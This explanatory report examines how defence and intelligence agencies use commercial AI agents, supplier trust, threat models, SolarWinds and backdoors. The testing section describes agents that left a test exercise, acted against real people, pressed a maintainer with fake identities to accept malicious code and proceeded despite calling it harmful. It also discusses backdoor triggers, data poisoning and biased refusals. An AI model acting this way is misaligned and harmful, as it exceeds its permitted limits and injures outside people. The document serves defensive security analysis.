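# Security of AI agents in defence and intelligence, and trust in their suppliers

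## How defence and intelligence agencies use commercial AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a model plans steps and uses tools to carry them out, for example by searching files, running code or sending messages. Armed forces and intelligence agencies began to use agents widely in 2026, and they buy most of the main components from commercial companies. The United States publishes more about this than other countries. Its Department of Defense gives staff access to models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) plans to put AI assistants into all of its analysts' software. The agencies did not make the commercial models and cannot fully inspect them, so they have to decide how far to trust the suppliers, and on what evidence.

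Two name changes can confuse readers of the American documents. The Department of Defense has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, although only Congress can change its legal name. In November 2026 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) became the Super Intelligence Office, as The Vanguard USA reported in *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In these documents, "super intelligence" covers the same technologies as the older "artificial intelligence".

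### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

An AI agent works toward a goal in steps. The model picks a step, receives the result, and picks another until the task is done, whereas a chatbot answers a question and leaves the person who asked to decide what to do with the answer. Examples of agents' tasks include replying to emails, updating software, and compiling source material into a draft report (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, 2026).

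In a hypothetical case, an intelligence staff receives several hundred reports each night from patrols, sensors and partner agencies. Early each morning, an AI agent reads them, queries a database of earlier sightings and drafts a two-page intelligence summary, which an analyst checks before it goes to the commander.

The agent works in a loop. Its software sends the model a block of text containing the staff's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the first reports. The model returns text that may include a tool request, such as a search for every sighting of one type of vehicle near a certain bridge in the past thirty days. The software runs the search and adds the results to the block, and the model produces either another request or the draft. The software carries out every request, using whatever access the staff have granted, so the model never queries the database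 directly.

The analyst therefore sees only the result of a series of choices. If the model never requests the search about the bridge, the summary will omit the sighting, and the analyst won't be able to tell from the summary that anything is missing. The model also receives the staff's instructions and the contents of other people's reports as one run of text, with no hard barrier between them.

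Systems can be agents to different degrees. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025), a short survey for a Department of Defense information centre, adopts a definition under which a system is more agentic if it has more complex goals and surroundings, adapts better, and depends less on people to carry out its work. The invented agent is somewhere in the middle of that scale, because it chooses its own searches but can send its draft only to the analyst.

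### The parts of an agent and who supplies them

A single organisation rarely makes every part of an agent. The table lists the parts of the invented agent and the kind of supplier that would usually provide each one.

| Part | What it does in the example | Who typically supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Shapes how the model reads reports and writes | The model's developer, from the web, licensed collections and paid annotators; the agency may add its own |
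| Model weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves) | Produce each tool request and the draft | A developer such as OpenAI or Google, or the publisher of an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run |
| Agent platform (the software and hosting on which agents are built and run) | Runs the loop and holds the instructions | The model's developer, or a separate company such as Palantir or Ask Sage |
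| Tools and connectors | Open the reports and query the database | The platform company, a database vendor, a contractor or the agency's own programmers |
| Software packages | Read file formats, handle logins, move data | Largely open-source projects, some of them run by volunteers |
| Cloud hosting | Supplies the computers and storage | Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle |
| Chips | Perform the model's calculations | Nvidia, or a cloud company's own designers |

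An agency that buys a system from one company can also depend on several others. The Army bought a platform from Ask Sage under a five-year contract worth up to $49 million. According to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, the platform uses OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft, Amazon's model service, Google's Gemini, models from the French company Mistral and several open-source models.

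The US Department of Defense dealt with services that depend on several suppliers long before it used AI agents. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) writes the department's security requirements for cloud services. Its *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2016), since replaced, described a company that runs its software on a second company's servers in a third company's data centre. DISA applied its requirements to all three and made the company holding the contract responsible for the whole arrangement. The guide also quoted a department instruction under which an organisation that uses an outside service has "no direct control" over how the provider applies or assesses the required protections. The contract establishes who is responsible but does not let the user see inside the provider's systems.

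An official who approves the summary agent can list some of its parts in advance, such as the version of the weights, the software packages and the database connector. Engineers can examine these before deployment and check later that they have not changed. The agent also relies on run-time dependencies, which are tools, documents or services that it picks up during a task and that nobody fixed beforehand. These include the overnight reports and every row that the database returns.

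GenAI.mil, the department's main AI platform, has had a large dependency of this kind since it opened. CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) described the platform's first model as "web-grounded against Google Search", meaning it draws on live search results when it answers. CDAO presented this as a protection against invented facts, which it may well be, but it also makes answers depend on web pages that outsiders wrote and can alter. The department has more control over collections it keeps itself, such as the more than 50,000 defence policy documents that CDAO (2026) arranged to make searchable through GenAI.mil in June 2026.

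Staff can share the agents they build on GenAI.mil with their teams "for immediate deployment", according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*. An agent that one office built in an afternoon may therefore become part of another office's routine work.

Whether a model counts as fixed can depend on the contract and on who controls the machine it runs on. If the summary agent sends its requests to a model on the supplier's own servers, the supplier may be able to replace the weights from one day to the next.

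### Impact levels and classified networks

DISA sorts cloud services into impact levels by the information they may hold. Level 2 is for unclassified information that needs no special control, level 4 is for controlled unclassified information, level 5 is for more sensitive controlled unclassified information and for unclassified national security systems, and level 6 is for classified information up to secret. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) stops at secret, and the department uses the label Impact Level 7 for environments above that.

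The department keeps classified work on separate networks. SIPRNet carries information classified up to secret, and JWICS carries top secret information. Most staff do their daily work on the unclassified network, NIPRNet.

### GenAI.mil and the agents built on it

In mid-2025, little military use of AI agents was publicly visible. Friar and Payne searched public military websites for "agentic warfare" and found no mention of it. The most notable project they could identify was Thunderforge, under which Scale AI had won a contract in March 2025 to bring AI into operational planning. They had only four hours for research, so there may have been more activity than they found.

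GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with one commercial product, Google's Gemini for Government, cleared for Impact Level 5. Within two months, the department had counted more than a million unique users and five of the six military services had made it their preferred platform, as DefenseScoop reported in *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. CDAO reported over 1.6 million users on 23 June 2026. By the start of July, the total was almost 1.7 million, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026).

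These totals count everyone who has ever used the platform. Regular use is much lower, and officials have not always distinguished between the two. In June Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, spoke of one and a half million people "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). In September his deputy, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about 500,000 of them seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Mazol's account is more careful and probably more accurate.

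The share of the workforce that uses these tools is uncertain. Michael put the workforce at 3.5 million and Mazol at 3 million, so 1.7 million users would be either 49 or 57 per cent. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published a day after Harper's article, reported a senior official's figure that conflicts with Mazol's unless the two men were counting different things or one was using an old total. Fortune (2026) observed in June that nobody had yet established whether the work produced with these tools was any good.

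For almost nine months, Gemini was the only model available. On 31 August 2026 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, a Starshield AI product that uses xAI's Grok model. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that officials had also meant to include Anthropic's Claude, until a dispute over permitted uses ended the plan. The department says the wider choice is a way to avoid dependence on one vendor.

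Agents became available in March 2026 with Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets staff build an agent without programming by describing what they want in ordinary language. By mid-April users had built more than 103,000 agents and run them about 1.1 million times, at around 180,000 runs a week, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense. That is fewer than two runs per agent per week. Since a popular agent may account for thousands of runs, a large share of the 103,000 must have been almost unused.

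Later counts are vaguer. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release from about five months after the launch, referred to "hundreds of thousands of agents", and CDAO repeated the phrase in June. On 30 June the head of CDAO, Cameron Stanley, spoke only of more than 100,000, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). The highest figure, more than half a million, appears in Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Google-sponsored page that promotes Google's product. The official statements, which count agents created, are compatible with that figure but do not confirm it. None gives the number in regular use.

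Many of these agents do modest work. The popular ones draft after-action reports and staff estimates, which a person is supposed to review, and others describe images or analyse financial data. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who complained in September that government systems offered far less than a private Claude subscription: "I can't build agents. I can't have GenAI.mil inside my inbox." However, the photograph above the quote shows sailors at Pearl Harbor learning to build agents on the platform. The most likely explanation is that the official wanted agents that other programs could call and that could act on live email, which Agent Designer did not provide. If so, most agents on GenAI.mil had less access to other systems than the invented agent with its database.

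A GenAI task force embeds its members with military units to build tools for them. Its leader, Captain Ryan Hetrick, said in November that one agent, developed with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Another agent cut the time needed to write a spot report, a short account of an event on the ground, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Both figures, reported by the trade publication MeriTalk, come from the team that built the tools, and they measure speed, not accuracy.

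### Cyber operations, classification and intelligence

Army Cyber Command is giving agents more consequential work. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington to build agents for a few roles, such as data engineers and exploitation analysts. By October it was planning an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, for work that includes running and defending the Army's network and attacking other networks. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that a human still checked all of this work and that staff decided task by task what an agent was allowed to do alone, according to MeriTalk (2026).

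A related Army programme, Project Griffin, aims to go further, with software that detects an intruder and responds without waiting for a person, within limits an operator sets in advance. The Army chose two companies from more than 100 submissions and planned to announce the first awards on 16 October.

That same month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot in which AI will help to classify information, a decision the department has historically reserved for specially designated officials. The pilot will use an Air Force system, the Automated Classification Management Environment, starting with a small deployment within six months. If it succeeds, the system is to become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence and Vincent, 2026) describes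 the order and reports that the department did not immediately answer when asked which commercial or other models the system uses. Feinberg's memo refers to "artificial intelligence-aided tools", so it is not clear that the system contains agents in the full sense.

The case for the pilot is that the present process is slow and prone to error, and the department has a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, agreed that over-classification does real harm, but he warned that an automated system could also misclassify faster than people do. He added that an adversary can piece together a secret from many individually harmless releases. Garrett Lee of Broadcom, a vendor, made a similar point about AI systems in general at the event where Hetrick spoke. Given maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans, a system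 might work out which units will soon be unready, although no single document contains that assessment. The summary agent could combine information in the same way, so its draft could be more sensitive than any report it read.

Commercial models already run on classified networks inside other companies' products. The best-known of these products is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the department uses in its intelligence and warfighting work. The department has also signed agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to bring their products to Impact Levels 6 and 7. How such companies should get there is still unsettled, and on 27 October 2026 Michael asked an advisory board to study how vendors obtain authorisation and network access, and how they might reach customer data on classified networks, as MeriTalk reported in *Pentagon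 Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

The CIA has disclosed more about its plans for AI than figures on its use. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had tested 300 AI projects in the past year. It wants to add AI "coworkers" to its analysts' software to help draft assessments, check findings and spot trends (The Decoder, *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*). Ellis expected analysts eventually to run teams of agents (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). He also said that the agency had recently produced its first intelligence report written entirely by AI (Semafor, *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans*, 2026), so the invented summary agent is close to something that exists.

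Much less is publicly known about allied services. Semafor mentions that Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was already using AI in 2024, but that is little evidence of whether it used agents or who supplied them.

### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

An analyst who reads the agent's draft, finds it sensible and passes it on is trusting the agent and everyone who supplied its parts. Trust means relying on someone whose conduct can't be fully checked. Trustworthiness means deserving that reliance, and assurance is the evidence of trustworthiness. People often use these words interchangeably. Robert Malpass, a senior official in the department's AI office, praised his testers for evaluating "the safety, the trust, the reliability" of AI workflows. He presumably meant trustworthiness when he said "trust".

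Staff may rely on an AI tool without having grounds to trust it, because their superiors want them to use it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the whole workforce to log in to GenAI.mil and use it daily, and one official told Vincent that subordinates could not submit work without running it through AI at least once. A count of users under such instructions measures reliance, but it is poor evidence that anyone has good reason to rely on the tool. A model may also be sound even if its buyer has no way to verify that, and an honest supplier can still deliver a part that somebody else has tampered with.

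The official who spoke to Breaking Defense pointed to the agents' Impact Level 5 authorisation as proof that they meet "rigorous security controls" for handling the department's information. The authorisation is relevant evidence, since DISA's requirements cover the separation and protection of data, the vetting of the provider's personnel, monitoring, penetration testing and an assessment of supply-chain risk. However, these are requirements for a cloud service, and the level depends on the sensitivity of the information the service holds. For the summary agent, such an authorisation would give good grounds to believe that outsiders cannot easily read the stored reports, but much weaker grounds to believe that the model will request the search about the bridge.

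Human review is the other form of assurance, but it takes time. To be sure the summary leaves nothing out, the analyst would have to read the several hundred reports, which is the job the agent was meant to take over. Hetrick's spot-report agent saves eighteen and a half minutes each time, minus any time someone spends checking its output.

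## Who would attack an agent's suppliers, and what they would gain

How much people should check an agent's output depends on who might interfere with it, and how. Security engineers record this in a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what access the attacker has, what the attacker wants and which defences the engineers assume are in place. In one possible threat model for the invented summary agent, a foreign intelligence service can alter an open-source package that the agent uses to open report files, and it wants the commander to miss preparations for a river crossing. The assumed defences are that the network has no internet connection and that an analyst reads every draft, though not the reports behind it.

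Changing one part of the threat model, such as the attacker's goal, can change the conclusion. The missing internet connection would be a serious obstacle if the same service wanted copies of the reports, but it is hardly an obstacle if the service only wants one sighting left out.

A threat model lists what could happen, whether or not there is evidence that it has. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 in which researchers had attacked agents in experiments and published their materials. Most of that evidence concerns single agents attacked through their prompts, memory or tools. Attacks that persist or unfold over a long time receive less coverage, at least in the studies they selected. A patient state would probably use such attacks, so much of the case for worrying about them rests on older supply-chain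 attacks and on accidents.

### Four sources of harm

Harm can come from an outsider who compromises a supplier, from an insider at the supplier, from a supplier acting for itself or its government, or from a model that misbehaves even though nobody tampered with it. Any of these could leave an analyst with the same faulty summary, but investigators would look for each in a different place, and each would need a different fix.

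An outsider who alters a component before it reaches the user commits a supply-chain compromise. The supplier is also a victim, so it has strong reason to help investigators. They need to show that the delivered component differs from the one the supplier meant to ship, and the remedy is to clean the supplier's systems and replace the component. If the agency drops the supplier, it may only move to another company that hasn't yet found its own intruder. The intruder may also have entered through a company that works for the supplier. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports, describes outsiders who reached a restricted Anthropic model through a contractor. It mentions only access to the model, which does not by itself let someone change the model's weights.

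An insider is harder to catch from outside the company than an outsider is. An employee with legitimate access could alter training data or an update and let the company's own systems sign the result. The delivered file would then match the supplier's records, so comparing the two would not reveal the change, as it would with an outsider's tampering. The useful evidence is in the company's internal logs of who changed what and who approved it. The remedy is to remove the employee, recheck everything they touched, and require a second person to approve changes. An agency can demand such controls in a contract but usually has to rely on the supplier to operate them.

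When the supplier itself is the suspect, its logs and signatures are much weaker evidence because it produced them. An agency has to look at who owns the company, which government can compel it, what the contract lets it change, and whether independent testers find anything odd. The agency may also need a second supplier or a copy of the model that it can run alone. Besides sabotaging its product, a supplier can withhold it. A model may even reflect a government's outlook without anyone having aimed it at a particular customer. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, wants AI vendors to list their data and components, partly so that agencies can avoid models trained on data shaped by Chinese censorship and propaganda. It proposed this in *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a comment to a US standards body.

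The clearest evidence that an untampered model can do serious harm comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise for agents on a simulated network 122 times, across seven models. In ten runs, agents left the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. A maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

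AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the exercise as impossible within its intended limits. An agent that summarises reports would work under very different conditions. But the set-up is less likely to explain the results of the follow-up research. AISI restarted Mythos 5 from summaries of its earlier actions, edited to state that the target was a real person unrelated to the test, and the model attacked as often as before. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reported that the model, when asked, agreed that the attack would be harmful and then went ahead with it. A model's own account of what it will do is therefore weak evidence.

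Even perfect provenance, a record of who made a component, from what, and whether anyone has altered it since, would not have helped here for any model in the test. The relevant evidence is how a model behaves under conditions close to its intended use, and the remedies are a different model or tighter limits on what the agent can do. Choosing another model can make a large difference. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, against 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. But a newer model is not necessarily safer. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

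Some of these failures begin with human error. Anthropic found four other incidents in which a testing partner's misconfiguration connected Anthropic's models to the open internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. The sources can also overlap. If the maintainer had approved the malicious code, users of that project would have suffered a supply-chain compromise by an outsider that was itself somebody else's AI agent.

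American guidance distinguishes tampering from misbehaviour. In October 2026 two security agencies and the national standards institute published advice on handling incidents in the training and testing of advanced models. The advice does not count an agent's action as a loss of control if it was caused by a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present) or a prompt injection (text written so that an agent reading it treats it as an instruction). In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security firm criticised that definition and argued that the advice neglects the organisations that incidents harm. The criticism is fair for the first hours of an incident, when the victim knows only that an agent has done damage and must be stopped. Afterwards the cause matters, because retraining a model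 will not remove an intruder from a supplier's servers.

### What a state would want

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient and to let them work at a larger scale, but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. A hostile state attacking an agent in a headquarters or an intelligence agency would still aim to spy, skew assessments, degrade a system at a chosen moment, or deny service.

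A spy would want the summary agent to work well for years, because its reports and drafts are valuable and its search requests reveal what the staff are worried about. An attacker who wants to skew assessments also needs the agent to stay in use, but wants it to omit certain sightings or give one partner's reports too little weight. FDD links this goal to Russia and to reflexive control, a Cold War technique of tricking opponents into acting against their own interests. FDD's example is "Pravda", a Russian network that spreads disinformation to influence what language models produce. Such an operation needs no access to a supplier if the agent uses web search.

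FDD attributes the third goal, degrading a system at a chosen moment, mainly to China. It interprets Chinese military doctrine as a plan to weaken an enemy's decision-making systems before a conflict begins, and it considers BRICKSTORM part of that plan. BRICKSTORM is a Chinese state-sponsored backdoor that went undetected for a long time in widely used business infrastructure. FDD may be right, but long-term access is equally useful for spying, so finding a backdoor doesn't establish what its owner meant to do with it.

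Denial of service is the easiest attack to notice, because the morning summary does not arrive. Staff can go back to reading the reports themselves if enough of them still have the time and practice.

For an attacker who wants to affect a battle or a crisis, one well-timed failure can be more useful than hundreds of small ones, because each failure gives the defenders a chance to find the cause. Suppose, for illustration, that each time the tool wrongly leaves something out of a summary, there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody notices and traces the omission to the altered component. After 60 omissions, the chance that the fault is still secret is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. An attacker who saves the fault for a single omission on one night has a 95 per cent chance of going undetected. Analysts are also more likely to rely on the tool after months of good summaries than after frequent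 errors.

The damage also depends on timing. In DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026), Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads both DISA and the Pentagon's cyber defence command, imagined an agent changing a network setting and cutting off an infantryman's radio during contact with the enemy. On an ordinary day in barracks, the same change would be a nuisance. Stanton was talking about mistakes by the military's own agents, but an attacker could aim for the same result.

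But a well-timed failure is hard to arrange. The attacker has to guess months ahead which component will still be in use, and the supplier may replace the model before then. The attacker can't rehearse on the real target without risking discovery, and the analyst may know about the bridge from another source. Spying is useful from the first day, so a state with access to a supplier would probably use that access to collect intelligence and keep sabotage in reserve.

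### SolarWinds and the reach of one supplier

SolarWinds, an American company, makes Orion, software for monitoring and managing computer networks. Hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, entered the company's systems in 2019 and planted a program on the machines that built Orion. Whenever those machines built a new version, the program replaced one source file with an altered one. SolarWinds signed the finished updates as usual and began sending them to customers in March 2020.

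Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered updates. The hidden code waited up to two weeks, then contacted a server the attackers controlled. The attackers chose a few victims to pursue further. In February 2021 the White House put the number at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, less than 1 per cent of the customers the attackers could have pursued. That restraint helps to explain why the operation lasted until December 2020, when the security company FireEye discovered it while investigating a theft from its own network.

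Orion was an attractive target because network-management software needs broad access. Even so, the SVR's operators had to move through each chosen network, stealing credentials and looking for useful files. An AI agent already has credentials and is designed to find useful files. A harmful query from the summary agent could look like the hundreds of legitimate ones it makes each night.

An agent can also generate more false information from what it is fed. Baek and colleagues describe a loop in which a manipulated input alters the agent's reasoning, the agent calls a tool as a result, the tool changes something outside the agent, and the agent later reads that change as fact. If the summary agent could write to the sightings database as well as read it, it could add a false entry one night and use it as evidence in the next day's draft.

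FDD says most agent failures happen because somebody gave the agent authority it should never have had, but it gives no count to support "most". The point fits the database example well, since read-only access would break the loop whatever had corrupted the model. However, read-only access would not stop the agent from leaving out a sighting.

### What changes on a classified network

The code hidden in Orion needed the internet to receive orders, so a copy on an isolated network would have been of little use to the attackers. A classified network's main protection is that an attacker who gets something in will still struggle to get information out. This offers much less protection against a model altered to ignore one type of vehicle, because the model doesn't need to receive orders or send anything back.

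Staff still have to import everything the agent needs, including new weights, software updates and partners' reports, often through controlled transfer points or on physical media. There are no public figures on attacks through these routes into classified networks, but industrial plants, which often isolate their control systems, offer a rough parallel. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, 24 per cent of respondents named compromised removable media as a way in, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. The share naming supply-chain compromise rose from 21 to 30 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). Military transfer rules are presumably stricter than those of most factories, so the percentages don't apply to classified networks, but the same routes exist there.

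Isolation also tends to delay patches, because somebody has to check each one and carry it onto the isolated network. Stanton said the military had put off maintaining its networks in general for three decades. He added that attackers with AI can now chain together flaws that each seem insignificant, which makes a backlog of minor patches more dangerous.

Delaying updates can protect an agency from malicious code sent through a supplier. An agency that waited nine months to install Orion updates would have escaped the SVR's code, because FireEye would have exposed it first. But the agency would also have gone those nine months without the security fixes in legitimate updates. Whether it is better to patch immediately or wait depends on whether attackers are more likely to get in through malicious updates or known flaws.

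The last change is in what an attacker could steal, because a draft that combines sources can be more sensitive than any one of them. US classification rules have long allowed for this. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a sensitive connection that none of them reveals alone.

Suppose one report records that a sensor east of the river has failed, another lists next week's patrol routes, and a third gives the date the replacement sensor will arrive. A summary agent might sensibly warn that nobody will be watching the eastern road until Thursday. An enemy who read that sentence would know when and where to move. If the software labels each draft with the highest classification among its sources, this draft's label will be too low.

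An agent that summarises reports can save a spy work. Copying several hundred reports from an isolated network and analysing them takes time, and a large transfer is easier to detect. A two-page summary already contains the analysis and is small enough to photograph or memorise. The agent's drafts therefore need their own protection, as do its search logs, which contain many of the same connections.

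### What attackers may soon be able to afford

Skilled hackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, which gave obscure suppliers some protection. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues that AI agents have removed this protection, because they cost so little to run that attackers can use them to search old code and forgotten websites. State-sponsored groups and extortion gangs already use such tools. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to numerous incidents involving them, including at federal civilian agencies. For now the tools gain speed by being less stealthy, so they suit extortion better than a covert operation against a defence supplier.

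A test published on 1 December 2026 suggests how much better the models underlying agents have become at breaking into networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to take administrative control of the network's research section without login credentials or human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

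The test conditions favoured the models, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, one group of Windows defences. The network ran automated protection on its machines, but no security team was watching or responding. The systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, and a router misconfiguration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

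The router mistake makes the test less informative about break-ins from the internet but more informative about attacks through suppliers, because an attacker who has corrupted an update also starts with a foothold inside the network. The simulated network also had no internet access or cloud identity services, which is unusual for a company but perhaps less so for an isolated government network. The comparison has limits, because the attacker would need somewhere to run the model, and smuggling a frontier model and its hardware into such a network is hardly practical.

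The more immediate danger is probably to the suppliers themselves, many of which are small, connected to the internet and less well defended than AISI's simulated company. If each attempt also cost $168, an attacker who already had a foothold in each of a thousand suppliers could attempt them all for less than $200,000. Gaining those footholds would cost extra, and developers' safeguards would hinder the attacks. Attackers may soon be able to avoid those safeguards, since Haigh expects open-weight models of similar ability during 2027, and a developer cannot monitor a model that an attacker runs privately.

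### The threat model applied to the summary agent

The table assumes that the summary agent runs on a classified network without an internet connection, and that the analyst reads the draft but not every report.

| Source of harm | Access | Goal or effect | Why the defences might miss it | Evidence that would identify it | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who compromises a supplier | A package that opens report files, altered before import | Hide one type of vehicle near the bridge on a chosen night | The draft looks complete, and the attack needs no outside connection | A difference between the imported package and the one its maintainers meant to publish | Replace the package and help the maintainers find the intruder |
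| Insider at the supplier | The model weights, before release | Give one partner's reports too little weight | The file matches the supplier's records | The supplier's logs of who changed the weights and who approved the change | Return to an earlier version and recheck the insider's other work |
| Supplier acting for itself or its government | Updates, support and contract terms | Withhold a needed update during a crisis, or favour one country's account of events | The supplier produces the signatures and logs | Ownership, governing law, contract terms and comparisons with other models | Switch to a second model or to a copy that the agency controls |
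| Model that misbehaves without tampering | The tools that the staff have granted | No hostile goal; the agent skips the database search and drafts as if it had made it | Every component is genuine | A record of the agent's tool requests, and tests on past nights for which the staff know the answer | Make the search compulsory, narrow the agent's access or change the model |

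## Hidden behaviour planted in a model

An attacker who wanted to hide one type of vehicle on one night would want the summary agent's model to work normally the rest of the time. A backdoor makes this possible because the hidden behaviour stays dormant until its trigger appears. A trigger can be a string of characters, a topic or a feature of the system the model runs on. In the invented case, the trigger might be any report that mentions both the vehicle and the bridge, and the model would leave that report out of the draft.

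### How a backdoor differs from a bias, an error or a restriction

A missing sighting could also have a more innocent cause. If the model overlooks a report because it is long and badly written, that is an ordinary error, and the model will probably overlook similar reports on any subject. If it regularly gives less weight to one partner's reports because of their style, that is a bias, and biases usually come from the training data without anyone planning them. A supplier may also announce that its model will not help with certain tasks, such as choosing targets. Such a restriction can leave a gap in a draft, but the agency can read about it beforehand and decide whether to accept it. A backdoor differs from all three because somebody plants it deliberately and conceals it.

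One real case is hard to classify. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company. It gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied only a phrase in the instructions about who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions. A second model graded the security of the code, and its verdicts were 91 per cent accurate on 85 responses that a person had also graded.

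With no added phrase, 19 per cent of the responses contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 per cent did. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is 43 per cent, or about 8 percentage points. Each version produced 250 responses, so roughly 48 programs were vulnerable in the first case and 68 in the second. The Tibet increase also seems to be the largest CrowdStrike found, and the largest of 120 differences will tend to overstate the real effect. However, mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

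The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases. In some of these, its reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, followed by a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the weights without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

CrowdStrike did not have enough information to establish the cause, but thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It favoured the explanation that training the model to follow Chinese political rules also taught it to associate certain names with bad things in general. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment.

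On this evidence, the weak code is better described as a bias than a backdoor. The politically sensitive terms make the fault more frequent, but it also appears in about a fifth of cases without them. The figures can't rule out sabotage, since a careful saboteur might prefer a small effect that looks like an accident. The refusals are closer to a restriction. China's rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", but a buyer who had read those rules would hardly expect the model to refuse an ordinary programming job.

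The harm to the user is the same whether or not anyone intended it. An outsider who knew about the bias might exploit it by placing the words that trigger it where a coding agent will read them. CrowdStrike tested the words only in the model's standing instructions, so it is unclear whether they would have the same effect in a document the agent reads.

### Three points of entry

Developers usually train a model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, most of it from the web. During post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and use tools. They first train it on examples of good responses (fine-tuning), then use rewards or comparisons between better and worse responses. An attacker can poison either stage by getting text into the data, without entering the developer's systems.

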